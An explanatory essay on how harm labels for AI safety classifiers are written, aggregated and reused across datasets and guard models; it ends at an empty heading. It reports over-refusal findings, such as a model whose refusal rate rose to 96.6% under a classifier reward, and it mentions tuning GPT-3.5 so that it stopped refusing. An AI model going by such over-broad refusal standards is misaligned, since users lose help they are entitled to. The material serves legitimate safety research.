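# Where the labels in AI safety classifiers come from and how they spread

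## How a judgment about harm becomes a classifier's label

A safety classifier is a model that takes a text or an image and labels it safe or unsafe, names a harm category, or gives it a score. Companies run safety classifiers on comment sections, on the pictures an image generator produces, and on both sides of a chatbot's conversations. Researchers use them to remove harmful pages from training data or to compare how often different language models produce unsafe output. To build a classifier, developers collect thousands of examples already labeled safe or unsafe and adjust the model until its outputs match the labels. They rarely write a definition of harm into it as a fixed rule. The people who assign the labels are called annotators, though language models now do much of this work.

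A safety classifier is trained to imitate somebody's judgment, so what it flags depends on who made the judgment and what instructions they had. The labels also spread, because a team that needs a classifier or a test often reuses an existing dataset, including its list of harms and its annotators' answers, instead of making a new one. Many systems may therefore get their standard of harm from a few sources. Whether that matters depends on the details of particular datasets.

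An image generator might produce a realistic picture of a man slaughtering a sheep in a courtyard for a feast. "There is blood in the picture" describes the image, while "The picture is unsafe" also applies a standard to it, which makes it a normative label. Two annotators can agree about every object in the picture and still give it different normative labels.

### The list of harms

Before any annotator sees the picture, somebody writes a taxonomy, a list of harm categories with their definitions. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early guard model, a safety classifier built on a language model to screen what users send to another model and what that model sends back. Its taxonomy had six categories, with guidelines separating allowed from disallowed content in each: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm,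 and criminal planning. A written description of the sheep's death fits none of the six, so it is safe under that policy. *SingGuard* (2026), a recent guard model that also handles images, has a default policy with more than 80 fine-grained risk types. That policy covers animal abuse, so somebody has to decide whether slaughter for food counts.

The judgment about harm lies as much in the guidelines as in the list of categories. Under Llama Guard's self-harm category, a reply to someone who expresses an intent to harm themselves is inappropriate if it doesn't link to health resources, even if it is entirely supportive. That rule is defensible, but it is a view about how to treat a person in distress, and the people at Meta who wrote the guideline chose it.

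Leaving a harm off the list is also a choice, and a harder one to notice. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, reviewed 174 categories in 17 taxonomies and other safety frameworks. Of the 144 categories whose definitions they could code reliably, 104 define harm by what the model produces, 25 by what the user intends, and 15 by the user's own condition or the effect on the user. None covers a child who tells a chatbot that another person is hurting them. Child abuse appears on many of the lists, but as content to suppress. An annotator working from such a list has no category for the child's disclosure, so a classifier trained on the annotator's answers has no labeled examples of such disclosures.

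### The question annotators answer

The annotator then gets the picture and a question, and the wording of the question can change the answer even when the rule stays the same. For *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues invented four simple rulebooks, among them a school meal policy and a code for dogs in apartment buildings. Some participants only reported whether certain features were present, such as high sugar content, while others read the rule and judged whether the item broke it. On average, the first group reported forbidden features more readily than the second group found violations, and models trained on the feature reports predicted too many violations. Similarly, a team that asks whether there is blood in the picture of the sheep, and treats every "yes" as a violation of the rule against gore, will probably get a classifier stricter than its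 annotators.

Dataset creators also have to decide whose standard annotators should apply. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish "descriptive" instructions, which invite annotators to give their own view, from "prescriptive" ones, which tell them to apply a written policy. Balagopalan and colleagues use "descriptive" for something else, so "own-view" and "policy-based" are safer names. Own-view labels are in effect survey answers, and they are only as representative as the people who took part. Policy-based labels encode the policy author's belief, which annotators are meant to apply consistently. Neither kind is better in general, since a researcher studying how people differ over hate speech needs own-view labels and a platform enforcing its own rules needs policy-based ones. Röttger and colleagues complain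 that most dataset creators never chose between the two, and so ended up with labels that neither show how opinions vary nor follow a policy.

In an experiment, they also had 60 crowdworkers in the UK, in three groups of 20, label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The own-view group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The policy group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and had detailed guidelines. The third group answered the policy question with only a one-sentence definition. On average, annotators' labels matched 73.9% of the time in the own-view group, 93.7% in the policy group and 72.5% in the third group. The short definition did not improve consistency; people seem to have filled the gaps with their own views. The experimenters had picked only posts that had split earlier annotators two to one, so the differences between the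 groups are more informative than the percentages themselves.

### What agreement measures

Percentages like these flatter the annotators. If most posts are harmless, two people who label without reading will still match often. Measures of inter-annotator agreement correct for this, and the best known is Cohen's kappa, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, sets out along with its rivals. Let $a$ be the share of items on which the annotators agreed, and $c$ the share on which chance alone would have made them agree, given how often each of them uses each label. Then

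$$\kappa = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa, the version for many annotators, was 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15 for Röttger and colleagues' three groups. The own-view group's 73.9% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.20 because chance alone would have produced about 67%, so the group achieved roughly a fifth of the possible improvement over chance.

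Dataset papers often report two measures related to kappa. Krippendorff's alpha counts disagreements instead of agreements, works with missing answers, and can treat a 2 against a 5 as worse than a 2 against a 3. The intraclass correlation is for numerical ratings and gives the share of their variation that comes from real differences between the items. It can be calculated for one annotator's rating or for the average of several. The figure for averages is usually higher because averaging cancels out individual quirks, so it can be high even when individual annotators disagree a good deal.

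These numbers are all hard to interpret. Suppose two annotators each call 90% of images safe. They would agree on 82% of images by chance, so if they agree on 85%, kappa is only 0.17. James calls this combination of low kappa and high raw agreement the kappa paradox, and it is likely in safety data wherever harmful items are rare. Tables that translate kappa into "fair" or "substantial" agreement are widely used, but researchers dispute their cut-offs.

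A low value can also have several causes, which can't be distinguished from the number alone. One annotator may have clicked through the sheep picture without looking. Another may have looked carefully and been unable to tell whether "animal abuse" includes slaughter for food. Two others may understand the rule but disagree about whether the picture is harmful. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, call these operational failure, policy ambiguity and value pluralism. The first calls for better training and quality control, the second for a clearer policy, and the third for deliberation about whose view should count. They found the first in real data, where some annotators marked a chatbot's harmless reply as unsafe because the user's message had been harmful. They concede that the second and third are hard to separate, since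 clarifying the policy on slaughter requires taking a side in the disagreement about it.

Sometimes the item itself lacks the information needed to label it. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026), a paper on subjective labelling tasks, gives the example of a reclaimed slur, which may or may not be hate speech depending on who wrote it.

When annotators follow a written policy, a low kappa means that the annotators or the guidelines need attention. When they are asked for their own views, the disagreement may be the finding. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) treats annotation as a measurement in four stages: define the concept (the construct), build an instrument for it (here, the taxonomy and its instructions), apply the instrument, and check the results. Agreement helps show whether a measurement is repeatable, but it cannot settle whether the measurement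 captures the construct, because annotators can share a misreading or follow a bad instruction in the same way. The 0.78 in the policy group is good evidence that 20 people applied the guidelines alike, but it doesn't show whether the guidelines are right about hate.

### From many answers to one label

Most classifiers train on one label per item, so somebody has to choose a rule for combining annotators' answers. Teams usually take a majority vote, but some average the ratings or bring in an adjudicator. For one of the tests of *Bielik Guard* (2026), a set of Polish safety classifiers, two annotators judged each text and a third settled their disagreements. Every rule gives somebody's answer less weight. Röttger and colleagues point out that combining answers defeats the purpose of asking annotators for their own views, because it reduces a range of beliefs to one.

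Suppose, for example, that two groups of annotators rate the sheep picture from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful). Group A's ratings average 4 and group B's average 2. The team takes the mean and labels the picture unsafe if it is 3 or higher.

| Pool of annotators | Mean rating | Label at a threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% group A, 50% group B | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.0 | unsafe |
| 20% group A, 80% group B | 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.4 | safe |

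The label in this example depends on who was recruited, even though nobody was careless or changed their mind. The mean rating is 2 plus twice group A's share of the pool, so the picture is labeled safe as soon as group A falls below half. The threshold matters just as much. With a threshold of 2, both pools make the picture unsafe, and with 3.5, both make it safe. If the team had written "above 3" instead of "3 or above", the equal pool would have made it safe too. A reader who sees only the final label can't recover the ratings, the mix of raters or the threshold.

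*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) collected harm ratings of generated images on a five-point scale, with separate questions about harm to the annotator and harm to others. Agreement across its deliberately varied pool of annotators was only 0.24. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) tested how much the choice of annotators matters. It trained a model to predict how each annotator in a toxicity dataset would label a new comment, then asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose which kinds of annotator should sit on a simulated jury. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the jury implied by the dataset's own annotators, and the change of jury altered 14% of the classifications. Eighteen moderators is a small sample, and the jurors' votes were predictions, but 14% is still a large effect for a choice that most teams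 leave to whoever signs up for the work.

### Training the classifier

Once the labels exist, training is fairly mechanical. Inan and colleagues had an in-house red team, specialists in provoking models into bad behaviour, label 13,997 prompts and responses. They used about three quarters of these to tune a language model to answer "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, to list the categories violated. The probability the model assigns to that first word serves as the score.

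Whoever deploys the classifier picks a threshold for its scores, separate from the one applied to the annotators' ratings. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that researchers using Perspective API, a free toxicity-scoring service from a Google subsidiary, chose their thresholds study by study and often did not report them.

The mix of safe and unsafe training examples also affects a classifier's labels. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on a guard model from the Chinese Qwen project, notes that doubling the share of safe examples in training made the model more permissive on borderline items. The team used this effect to train lenient and strict models on different mixes, then marked the items on which the two disagreed as "controversial". Users can count controversial items as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode).

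Newer guard models are less tied to a fixed standard. Llama Guard reads its policy as part of its input. To teach it to enforce only the categories listed, its developers removed the violated category from the policy in some training examples and changed the label to "safe". SingGuard lets an operator narrow, extend or replace the rules at run time. Operators of such models control much of the taxonomy, but they presumably have less control over how the model interprets words like "abuse" or "encourage", since it learned those boundaries from examples that other people labelled.

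### What people do with labelled data

Labelled datasets are used to test classifiers as well as train them. A benchmark is a fixed set of items whose labels serve as the right answers, so a classifier's score measures its agreement with the benchmark's annotators. In strict mode, the largest Qwen3Guard model scores 91.4 on prompts from the Aegis benchmark and 68.9 on ToxicChat. In loose mode, it scores 76.0 and 82.8. (These are F1 scores out of 100, which fall when a classifier misses unsafe items or flags safe ones.) The same model scores higher or lower depending on whether it treats doubtful cases the way the benchmark's builders did. The Bielik Guard team tried to avoid this problem when comparing its model with three rivals by having annotators judge flagged texts separately under each model's own taxonomy. They annotated only flagged texts, so the comparison covers false alarms but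 leaves out harmful texts that every model missed.

Developers also use labels to change how a chatbot behaves. The Qwen Team rewarded a small language model whenever Qwen3Guard classified its output as safe. In the mode without step-by-step reasoning, the model's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. Many of those refusals were reasonable, because most of the test prompts were harmful. But a second version, whose reward also counted helpfulness and penalised refusing, refused only 5.3% of the time and still scored far above the original on safety. A classifier's standard of harm can thus shape another model's behaviour, and the rest of the reward affects how much that model relies on refusing.

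The last use is grading other models. A classifier or an LLM judge (a language model prompted to label content in place of a human annotator) scores a model's answers, and the share labeled safe becomes that model's published safety rate. The same kinds of model also produce training labels. For example, several Qwen models voted on the labels for Qwen3Guard's training data. Like people, these models can label the same item differently, though perhaps less often. Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label items from BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset, and any two models gave conflicting labels to 10 to 20% of the items.

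The Qwen Team sensibly graded the tuned model with models other than Qwen3Guard, the classifier used to train it. They used WildGuard, another developer's guard model, and an LLM judge that was a version of one of the models that had voted on Qwen3Guard's labels. WildGuard rated 98.1% of the second version's answers safe, and the judge rated 86.5% of them safe.

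## Who labelled the main text safety datasets, and under whose rules

Outsiders know about a safety dataset's annotators mostly from a few paragraphs in the paper that released it. The papers for the best-known text datasets describe small teams applying rules written by researchers, often after passing a test of their agreement with the researchers. Papers since 2024 also describe language models taking over part of the labelling.

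### The datasets and what their makers disclosed

In 2022, Anthropic released two of the oldest datasets still in circulation. For the red-team dataset, crowdworkers talked to a language model and tried to get harmful replies from it. The helpful-harmless dataset records which of two replies a person preferred. Because both replies may be bad, a preference doesn't show whether the chosen reply is safe, so teams that later borrowed Anthropic's prompts had to produce their own safety labels.

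Two datasets from 2023, OpenAI's moderation test set and ToxicChat, contain human verdicts on single prompts. *GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024), a benchmark that pools 40 safety datasets, gives basic figures for both. OpenAI's set has 1,680 prompts, 31% of them unsafe. ToxicChat has 5,083 prompts that people typed into a public chatbot demo. Only 7% of these are unsafe, so a raw agreement figure for ToxicChat would mean very little.

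Four later papers describe their annotation in more detail. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) and *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) present two datasets from the same group at Peking University. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) presents NVIDIA's first safety dataset. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) presents the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuardMix, which has a large training part (WildGuardTrain) and a small test part (WildGuardTest).

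| Dataset | Who gave the labels | Categories | Size, procedure and agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation test set (2023) | People | OpenAI's own; eight | 1,680 prompts |
| ToxicChat (2023) | People | Harmful or not; adversarial or not | 5,083 prompts |
| Llama Guard training data (2023) | Meta's in-house red team | Meta's own; six | 13,997 prompts and responses, not public |
| BeaverTails (2023) | About 70 full-time annotators, all college-educated; country, age and gender not reported | Peking University group; 14 | 333,963 entries; 3.34 answers per question-answer pair on average; rule for combining them not reported; 81.68% agreement on safe or unsafe |
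| PKU-SafeRLHF (2024) | 28 full-time annotators advised by GPT-4; country, age and gender not reported | Same group; 19, with three levels of severity | 265,000 question-answer pairs; rule for combining answers not reported; 82.3% to 88.2% agreement between groups of checkers |
| Aegis 1.0 (2024) | 12 annotators and two quality checkers | NVIDIA; 13 main and nine rarer | 26,541 items; at least three answers each; about 74% agreement |
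| WildGuardTrain (2024) | Mostly GPT-4 | Allen Institute team; 13 | 86,759 items; GPT-4 matched the human majority on 82% to 95% of a 500-item sample |
| WildGuardTest (2024) | English-speaking crowdworkers; number, country, age and gender not reported | Same 13 | 1,725 prompt-response pairs; majority of three answers; Fleiss' kappa 0.50 to 0.72 |

The Peking University group took its 14 categories from earlier research on harmful text from language models, and the Allen Institute team based its 13 on a 2021 list of risks by Weidinger and others. Ghosh and colleagues explain their choices more openly than most. They kept the categories that OpenAI's moderation service, Perspective API and Llama Guard had in common, partly because the overlap makes models easier to compare. They then split some of Llama Guard's broad categories, such as the one combining violence and hate, because customers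 would find the distinction useful. These reasons make sense for a company but have little to do with what is harmful.

NVIDIA's annotators could also mark an item "Needs Caution" when they found it ambiguous, and did so for about 13% of items. NVIDIA trained one model that treats these items as unsafe and another that treats them as safe, and left users to choose between them.

### Who the annotators were

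Ji and colleagues give the fullest account of hiring. A contractor, AIJet Data, recruited the BeaverTails annotators from a pool of about 200 people. Candidates had to have passed the College English Test and then match the research team's answers on at least 90% of a trial set. About 70 qualified. They earned roughly $7 to $9 an hour and presumably worked in China, since the paper compares their pay with Beijing's minimum wage, though it names no country. It records nothing else about them apart from their education and English.

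It is unclear from the paper why the other 130 or so were not selected. Some may have been careless. Others may have read every item closely but disagreed with the researchers, and the test would have screened them out too.

Even after the screening, the research team rejected every batch of labels it inspected for the first two weeks. The researchers and annotators disagreed about whether a false answer counts as a harmful one, and about how a chatbot should handle topics such as gun control or the legalisation of marijuana. The researchers then broke the judgment into yes-or-no questions about the 14 categories. Over two months, annotators' agreement with the researchers rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

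That is roughly how policy-based labelling should work, but it means the labels are better evidence of what a research group thought in the spring of 2023 than of what the 70 annotators thought. The group seems to have been aware of this, and did not require full agreement, partly because that might add more of the researchers' own biases. It also acknowledged that the annotators' "similar cultural backgrounds" could narrow the preferences in the data, and planned to recruit through international crowdwork platforms. A year later, for PKU-SafeRLHF, it hired 28 people, again comparing their pay with Beijing's minimum wage, and used GPT-4 alongside them.

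Rao and colleagues hired the WildGuardTest annotators through Prolific, a crowdwork platform. They required English, at least 200 earlier submissions, an approval rate of 99%, and 80% agreement with the researchers on a screening task. Their appendix on annotation is the only public record of how these people worked, and it gives no headcount and no countries. Its pay figures are also hard to reconcile. At the stated $2.50 per annotated item, three answers to each of 1,725 items would have cost about $12,900, but the stated total, including screening and bonuses, is $4,305. Perhaps the $2.50 covered all three answers.

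Text safety datasets as a whole are no more varied. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open text datasets on the safety of language models, published between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 113 are only in English and ten only in Chinese. About half were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who published them. The organisations that contributed to the most datasets are American: Stanford and the Allen Institute (15 each) and Meta (13).

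Aya Red-teaming, a multilingual dataset from 2024, marks each harmful prompt as "global" if people almost anywhere would recognise the harm, or "local" if the harm depends on a particular culture or history. The datasets in the table have no such field. The BeaverTails instructions, for instance, list eating dog meat among the controversial topics on which a chatbot should stay neutral. That rule is reasonable in a place where people argue about the practice, but in the finished dataset a label based on it looks the same as one about bomb-making.

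### How far they agreed

The agreement figures in the table are on different scales, and most are raw percentages. The BeaverTails figure can be roughly corrected for chance. About 55% of its entries are labelled unsafe, so two annotators who assigned labels at random at that rate would agree about 51% of the time. The reported 81.68% agreement therefore corresponds to a kappa of about 0.63, which is well short of perfect even though the annotators had passed the same test and worked from the same handbook.

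WildGuardTest offers a cleaner comparison, because the same annotators answered three questions about each item. Their kappa was 0.72 on whether the chatbot's reply was a refusal, 0.55 on whether the user's request was harmful, and 0.50 on whether the reply was harmful. All three questions came with written definitions, but judging whether a reply is a refusal is mostly descriptive, while judging harm is normative, and the annotators disagreed more often about harm. Taking the majority answer hides most of those disagreements. Because annotators could also answer "unsure", there were items on which no two gave the same answer. Rao and colleagues dropped these, so the most doubtful cases are missing from the test.

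Ji and colleagues report that the annotators they hired and trained for PKU-SafeRLHF agreed with the researchers on 83.8% of items. GPT-4 agreed with the researchers slightly more often, on 86.2% of items.

### GPT-4 as adviser and annotator

These figures are harder to interpret because GPT-4 both advised the PKU-SafeRLHF annotators and checked their work. It first assessed each question and answer and recommended labels, with reasons, which the annotators could see as they made their own decisions. GPT-4 then checked 20% of each batch, and if fewer than 80% of those labels passed, the batch went back for relabelling. An annotator who often overruled GPT-4 therefore risked having to redo the work. Human inspectors and researchers took their own samples only after GPT-4's check.

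The group did this because people had labelled BeaverTails inconsistently even after extensive training, and human inspection had become the bottleneck. The group reports that the new procedure made the labels more consistent. But some of that consistency may come from annotators deferring to GPT-4's advice, and the published figures don't separate this from real agreement. It isn't clear whether the people behind the 83.8% had seen that advice.

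GPT-4 labelled WildGuardTrain, and people checked its labels. GPT-4 also wrote many of the prompts. Rao and colleagues gave it a topic and asked for requests that a language model should refuse, then separately asked for innocent requests that sound alarming, such as how to smash a ball in tennis. Other models wrote replies, some under instructions to comply and some under instructions to refuse. GPT-4 then labelled the results, and the team moved any item whose label didn't match the intended one.

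The team checked GPT-4's labels against human answers on 500 items. GPT-4 agreed with the human majority on 92% of the labels for requests, 95% of those for refusals and 82% of those for harmful replies. Rao and colleagues conclude that the labels are of high quality. That seems right for requests and refusals but a bit generous for replies, where GPT-4 differed from the human majority on about 90 of the 500 items. The WildGuardTest annotators also agreed least with each other on the labels for harmful replies, so some of those 90 items may have no clear answer.

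The harm labels for 1,888 training prompts from real chat logs have a weaker basis, since they come from OpenAI's moderation service. When the WildGuard team tested that service on the requests in WildGuardTest, it scored an F1 of 12.1 out of 100, presumably mainly because it missed harmful requests outside its own short list of categories. Some of the chat-log prompts labelled benign are therefore probably harmful by WildGuard's own standard. They make up at most about 2% of the training set, so the damage is limited.

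GPT-4 had some influence even on the human-labelled test set. After the vote, the researchers ran GPT-4 over the items and rechecked those where it disagreed with the annotators. This is an easy way to catch mistakes, but a mistaken human label was rechecked only if GPT-4 hadn't made the same mistake.

### Two rulebooks compared

BeaverTails and WildGuardMix are useful to compare because people labelled BeaverTails, a model labelled most of WildGuardMix, and both teams published their labelling instructions.

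BeaverTails and WildGuardMix label different units. BeaverTails annotators label a question and its answer together, so a good answer can make the pair safe. For example, the pair is safe if somebody asks how to steal from a shop and the chatbot talks them out of it. WildGuardMix labels the two parts separately, so the same request would be labelled harmful and the reply would not. A team that merges the datasets without noticing this difference will teach its classifier that the same exchange is both safe and unsafe.

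The instructions differ just as much in length. BeaverTails annotators had a handbook with notes and examples under each of the 14 categories. WildGuard's human annotators had a page of definitions in four groups (hateful or explicit language, malicious uses, misinformation, and privacy), plus a catch-all for anything harmful by common sense. The prompt that Rao and colleagues print for GPT-4's classifications has no definitions. They ask GPT-4, "Should the User's request be answered according to reasonable AI assistant policies?", then whether the reply refuses, and whether it is harmful. They tried adding guidelines, but the short version performed best across their evaluations. This leaves GPT-4, and so presumably the people at OpenAI who trained it, to decide what counts as reasonable.

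The BeaverTails handbook lists "encouraging users to participate in demonstrations" as an example in its category for violence and incitement. In another category, which covers politics, answers should be neutral and strong opinions count as unsafe. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that teachers are holding a lawful march for better pay and asks whether to go, and the chatbot says yes and suggests bringing friends. An annotator who follows the handbook's text would mark this exchange unsafe, perhaps under both categories.

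Under WildGuard's definitions, there is little reason to call the exchange harmful. A lawful march isn't an illegal activity, the reply contains no falsehood or insult, and most people wouldn't call it harmful by common sense. GPT-4, prompted about reasonable policies, would very likely label the request as one that should be answered. So the same exchange would probably be labelled unsafe in one dataset and safe in the other, even if nobody made a mistake.

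Some BeaverTails annotators may have taken the line about demonstrations to cover only riots, since it appears in a list that begins with violent crimes, arson and street shootings. They could also ask the researchers questions almost daily, and the answers may have changed how they applied the rule. The handbook is good evidence of the stated procedure, but finding out what annotators did with it would require searching the dataset for exchanges about peaceful marches and checking their labels.

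BeaverTails is stricter than WildGuard in some respects but more lenient about false statements. Under its handbook, annotators mark a false statement harmful only when it concerns safety, law or morality. In one example, a chatbot is asked what happened on January 6th and invents a presidential election in Ukraine, which annotators are to mark safe. WildGuard's definition of misinformation covers "content spreading false information" without that limit, so an annotator who takes it literally would mark the invented election harmful.

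Bassani and Sanchez pooled several datasets, including BeaverTails, for their benchmark. No generally accepted taxonomy exists, so they reduced every label to safe or unsafe. After inspecting the categories, they concluded that the datasets share the same basic distinction despite labelling differences. That is surely right for weapons, child exploitation and suicide, and such cases are a large part of any safety dataset. It doesn't hold for political protest or false statements about history.

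The Peking University group's next dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, covers more political content. It has categories for disrupting public order and for endangering national security, which includes subverting the government and splitting the country. Its severity scale counts private discussion of "reactionary topics" as minor harm and organising unauthorised medium-sized protests as moderate harm. In the handbook's worked example, a user who is disappointed with society asks how to protest against the government. Annotators learn to class a reply that proposes fake accounts, misleading posts and a demonstration as moderate harm. WildGuard's 13 categories include nothing on public order, though its annotators would probably also object to that reply because of the deception.

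These norms are only partly Chinese. For its severity levels, the group drew on American film and television ratings, a European rating system for video games, US emergency management guidance and Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks. The scale also has gaps unrelated to politics. For example, it counts "group abuse or slaughter of animals" as moderate harm, which gives an annotator little help in rating a description of a sheep slaughtered for a feast.

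### Which sets are still in use

Datasets from 2022 and 2023 are old by the standards of this field. The replies in BeaverTails come from Alpaca-7B, a small model that nobody would deploy today, and the dataset's human labels describe harms as such a model would produce them. Oesterling and colleagues still took items from it in 2026 to study how language models disagree as annotators. Two papers from September 2026 on training language models also cite Peking University datasets, *Suan* (2026) citing BeaverTails and *PoEM* (2026) citing PKU-SafeRLHF, though a citation is weaker evidence than use. The Qwen Team reported scores on ToxicChat and Aegis in 2025, and used WildGuard, the guard model trained on WildGuardTrain, to grade another model's answers. The original Llama Guard is now mostly a historical baseline, since Meta has released several newer versions.

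Newer datasets rely more on language models. For *Aegis2.0* (2025), NVIDIA combined human labels with labels from language models, under a revised taxonomy of 12 core and nine finer categories. It used only open models whose licences allow commercial use, whereas the Allen Institute had used GPT-4. *AprielGuard* (2025), a guard model from the software company ServiceNow, was trained entirely on synthetic data. Its developers adopted a 16-part taxonomy from a benchmark called SALAD, after considering which taxonomies already had test sets. They then had language models, some of them deliberately uncensored, write unsafe text for each category. If a model refused or wrote something harmless, an LLM judge and a keyword search removed the result. The developers labelled the remaining text unsafe because a model had written it when instructed to write something unsafe.

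## How prompts, categories and labels pass from one dataset to the next

In their review of open text datasets for AI safety, Röttger and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 published in 2024 took items from earlier datasets, up from 10 of 43 in 2023. Ten of the 34 consisted entirely of such items.

The review covers datasets that anyone can download from GitHub or Hugging Face. It includes any text that can be used to prompt a language model, and it defines safety broadly, from gender bias to power-seeking. It excludes images, audio and code, and its cutoff date is 17 December 2024. Röttger and colleagues started with 44 datasets they knew, added 51 that other researchers suggested, and found the last 49 by following references. They say they probably missed some, and no such search can find companies' private datasets. Most of the datasets are only in English, so most of what later teams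 can borrow is too.

Machine learning researchers have long reused datasets. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) studied which benchmark datasets researchers used across the field. It found that research communities concentrated on fewer datasets over time, often ones made for a different task, and that the field as a whole relied on datasets from a small number of elite institutions. Safety research could easily follow the same pattern. A team that reuses a safety dataset may inherit someone's view of harm, whereas the labels on photographs of dogs are mostly factual.

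How much a new dataset inherits from the views behind an earlier one depends on whether it reuses the prompts, which reflect somebody's idea of what to ask about, or the labels, which record their judgments.

### Copied prompts with new labels

BeaverTails takes its prompts from earlier datasets and adds new answers and labels. Ji and colleagues collected more than 28,000 prompts from Anthropic's red-team data and a Chinese safety dataset by Sun and others. Anthropic's items are whole conversations, so the team kept only the opening question of each and added context where a question was too short to make sense. The larger release contains 16,851 different prompts.

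BeaverTails keeps the choice of topics from Anthropic's dataset but none of its judgments. The topics reflect what crowdworkers in 2022 thought might provoke a chatbot. If none of them asked about some kind of harm, the BeaverTails annotators had no answers about it to judge, unless Sun's dataset filled the gap. BeaverTails also keeps only the opening questions from the conversations, so if a crowdworker began with something innocent and made the real request three messages later, the request was left out.

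*Granite Guardian*, IBM's 2024 paper on its guard models, describes PKU-SafeRLHF as including prompts from BeaverTails, which adds another generation to this family of datasets. Finding data outside the family can be hard. *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, a 2024 audit of Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, looked for other open datasets that record people's preferences about both helpfulness and harmlessness, and found two. One was BeaverTails, which the audit notes was itself made from Anthropic's data. The audit also reports that 55% of BeaverTails outputs are harmless, whereas the original paper by Ji and colleagues reports that 55% are unsafe, so a dataset's own paper is a better guide to its contents than the papers that cite it.

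### Merged datasets and machine-made categories

Other teams combine several datasets under a single taxonomy. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) wanted at least 200 questions in each of the 66 categories of *SALAD-Bench*. They took questions from public datasets and generated the rest with a version of GPT-3.5 that they had fine-tuned on about 500 harmful exchanges so that it would stop refusing.

| Source of SALAD-Bench's basic questions | Questions |
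|---|---|
| Tuned GPT-3.5 | 15,433 |
| Anthropic's helpful-harmless data | 4,184 |
| Anthropic's red-team data | 659 |
| AdvBench, a 2023 set of harmful instructions | 359 |
| Five other public datasets | 683 |
| Total | 21,318 |

Anthropic's two datasets supplied 4,843 (82%) of the 5,885 borrowed questions but only 23% of all the questions, because most of the benchmark is synthetic.

Li and colleagues then had to remove harmless questions. To reduce manual review, they scored each question with a reward model, a model trained to predict people's preferences, and classed a question as harmful if its score passed a threshold. The Peking University group had trained this reward model on SafeRLHF, so the preferences of that group's annotators helped determine which of Anthropic's questions counted as harmful. Given the overlap between the datasets, the reward model's training data probably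 included answers to some of the questions it scored. The task also differed slightly from its training, because SafeRLHF compares answers and Li and colleagues gave the model only questions.

The researchers used three open language models to sort the borrowed questions into the 66 categories, and accepted a category only when all three models agreed. They presumably dropped questions on which the models disagreed. Four of the paper's authors checked 458 questions, agreed with the assigned category for 94.3% of them, and judged 96.7% to be unsafe. These figures are high, but the checkers had also created the taxonomy, so the check mainly shows that the models applied the categories as intended.

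One of the worked examples in the models' instructions is just a person's statement that they want to kill themselves, and it teaches the models to label such statements as self-harm. The label is sensible for the topic, but it puts a person in distress in the same category as someone asking for methods, and a benchmark of unsafe questions has no separate category for people in distress.

SALAD-Bench also includes MD-Judge, a model that classifies other models' answers as safe or unsafe. Li and colleagues trained it partly on question-answer pairs from BeaverTails and ToxicChat, and used GPT-4 to label answers to questions that they had disguised with attack techniques. The safety labels from the older datasets seem to have been passed on along with the text. A company that publishes a safety rate from MD-Judge is therefore relying in part on the Peking University annotators' labels in BeaverTails,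 whether or not it knows this.

For *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) merged categories more than prompts. They started from the taxonomies of ten earlier datasets, including AdvBench and HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark from the Center for AI Safety. They split broad categories such as "illegal activities" into narrower ones and had GPT-4 sort the old prompts into the draft list. Four authors read the prompts that fitted no category and revised the list until they all agreed it needed no more changes, which left 44 categories. The work also showed that the earlier datasets were unbalanced, with more than three times as many prompts about fraud as about self-harm.

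SORRY-Bench has ten prompts per category, many of them new because the old datasets had too few usable ones. Only 26 of its 440 prompts are identical to a prompt in the source datasets. That count probably understates how many came from those datasets, because Xie and colleagues rewrote every prompt as an instruction, and a question rewritten this way no longer matches its original. Even so, they clearly did much more than copy existing prompts.

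SORRY-Bench defends narrow categories on the grounds that users can ignore the ones they disagree with. Somebody who thinks a chatbot may give legal advice, for example, can drop that category. This answers part of the worry about inherited norms, at least for users who look at the categories separately, but it doesn't help with doubtful prompts inside a category. The benchmark's more than 7,000 human judgments concern whether a model's answer fulfils the request, and the request is assumed to be unsafe. If a question about slaughtering a sheep at home were placed under "Animal-related Crimes", a model that explained how to do it would count as having fulfilled an unsafe request, even where home slaughter is legal.

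Rules for scoring answers also pass from one dataset to the next. One simple rule counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for testing whether tuning damages a model's safety, lists 29 such phrases. Of these, 27 appear in the same order in one of the lists in *SALAD-Bench* (Li and colleagues, 2024), including the unusual "If you have any other non-malicious requests". Two teams are unlikely to have written that independently, so both lists probably come from an older one. The *SALAD-Bench* list includes the single word "illegal", and a match counts anywhere in the answer, so an answer that warns that something is illegal and then explains how to do it would count as a refusal. Li and colleagues used keyword matching only to find questions that models often refuse, and they describe it as prone to error.

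### A company's usage policy as the list of harms

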